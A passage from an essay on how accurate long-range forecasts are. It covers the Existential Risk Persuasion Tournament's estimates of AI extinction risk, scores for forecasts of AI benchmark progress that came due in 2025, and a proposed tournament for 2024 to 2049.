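The ranking measure also doesn't distinguish a forecast of 3 per cent from one of 30 per cent. If a specialist had divided all her probabilities by ten, her ranking of the countries, and therefore her result, would have been the same. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, a crude definition of expertise and rushed forecasters. They had more than twenty countries to compare, but there aren't twenty other races to compare with the one between emulations and other AI.

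Other evidence over such periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for studies that had checked old forecasts, and a new study that Open Philanthropy then commissioned. It was hard to learn much from any of these studies, partly because many of the original forecasts were too vague to score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

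The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes and of many nearer-term events. They forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody could check in time. According to *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement. Many of the movement's members worry about advanced AI, so the experts may not have been typical of their fields.

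The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The gap hardly narrowed over months of argument.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. The next table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened by the summer of 2025.

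| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on the MATH competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on the MMLU exam questions | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores look close, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The logarithmic scores were −3.8 and −2.5, which means the result favours the experts by almost 4 to 1. The combined odds for all four questions would be about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but they aren't, because language models improved faster than expected and that one surprise affected all four. The combined evidence may not be much stronger than the Olympiad result alone.

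Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how worried they were about extinction. Comparing short-run accuracy therefore did not help settle the disagreement between 0.38 and 3 per cent.

### From five years to fifty

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions unlike the one about emulation. In the American intelligence tournaments of the 2010s, their methods produced Brier scores 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of rival groups on more than 400 questions. But the organisers wanted rapid feedback, so they chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that experts gave a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested these methods on rare events, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect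 the benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the gains may be limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

The nuclear forecasts are the best evidence that short-run accuracy lasts, since the specialists' lead at five years was still there at 25. On borders, where they had no lead at five years, accuracy fell faster. But these are comparisons between groups, on a subject where the causes stayed much the same for decades. A forecaster who does well on next year's AI benchmarks may simply be good at extending recent trends. That skill will be less useful in 2050 if ems have arrived and trends from the 2020s no longer apply.

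A good test would have the same people answer many slow questions and score their forecasts at both short and long horizons. Tetlock and colleagues have suggested a new tournament for 2024 to 2049. It could cover dozens of technologies that might or might not mature, such as a complete map of a mouse brain, commercial fusion and robots that can build a house, and record each person's forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Around 2050, researchers could compare each forecaster's early scores with their late ones, though the tournament wouldn't settle who was right about emulation.
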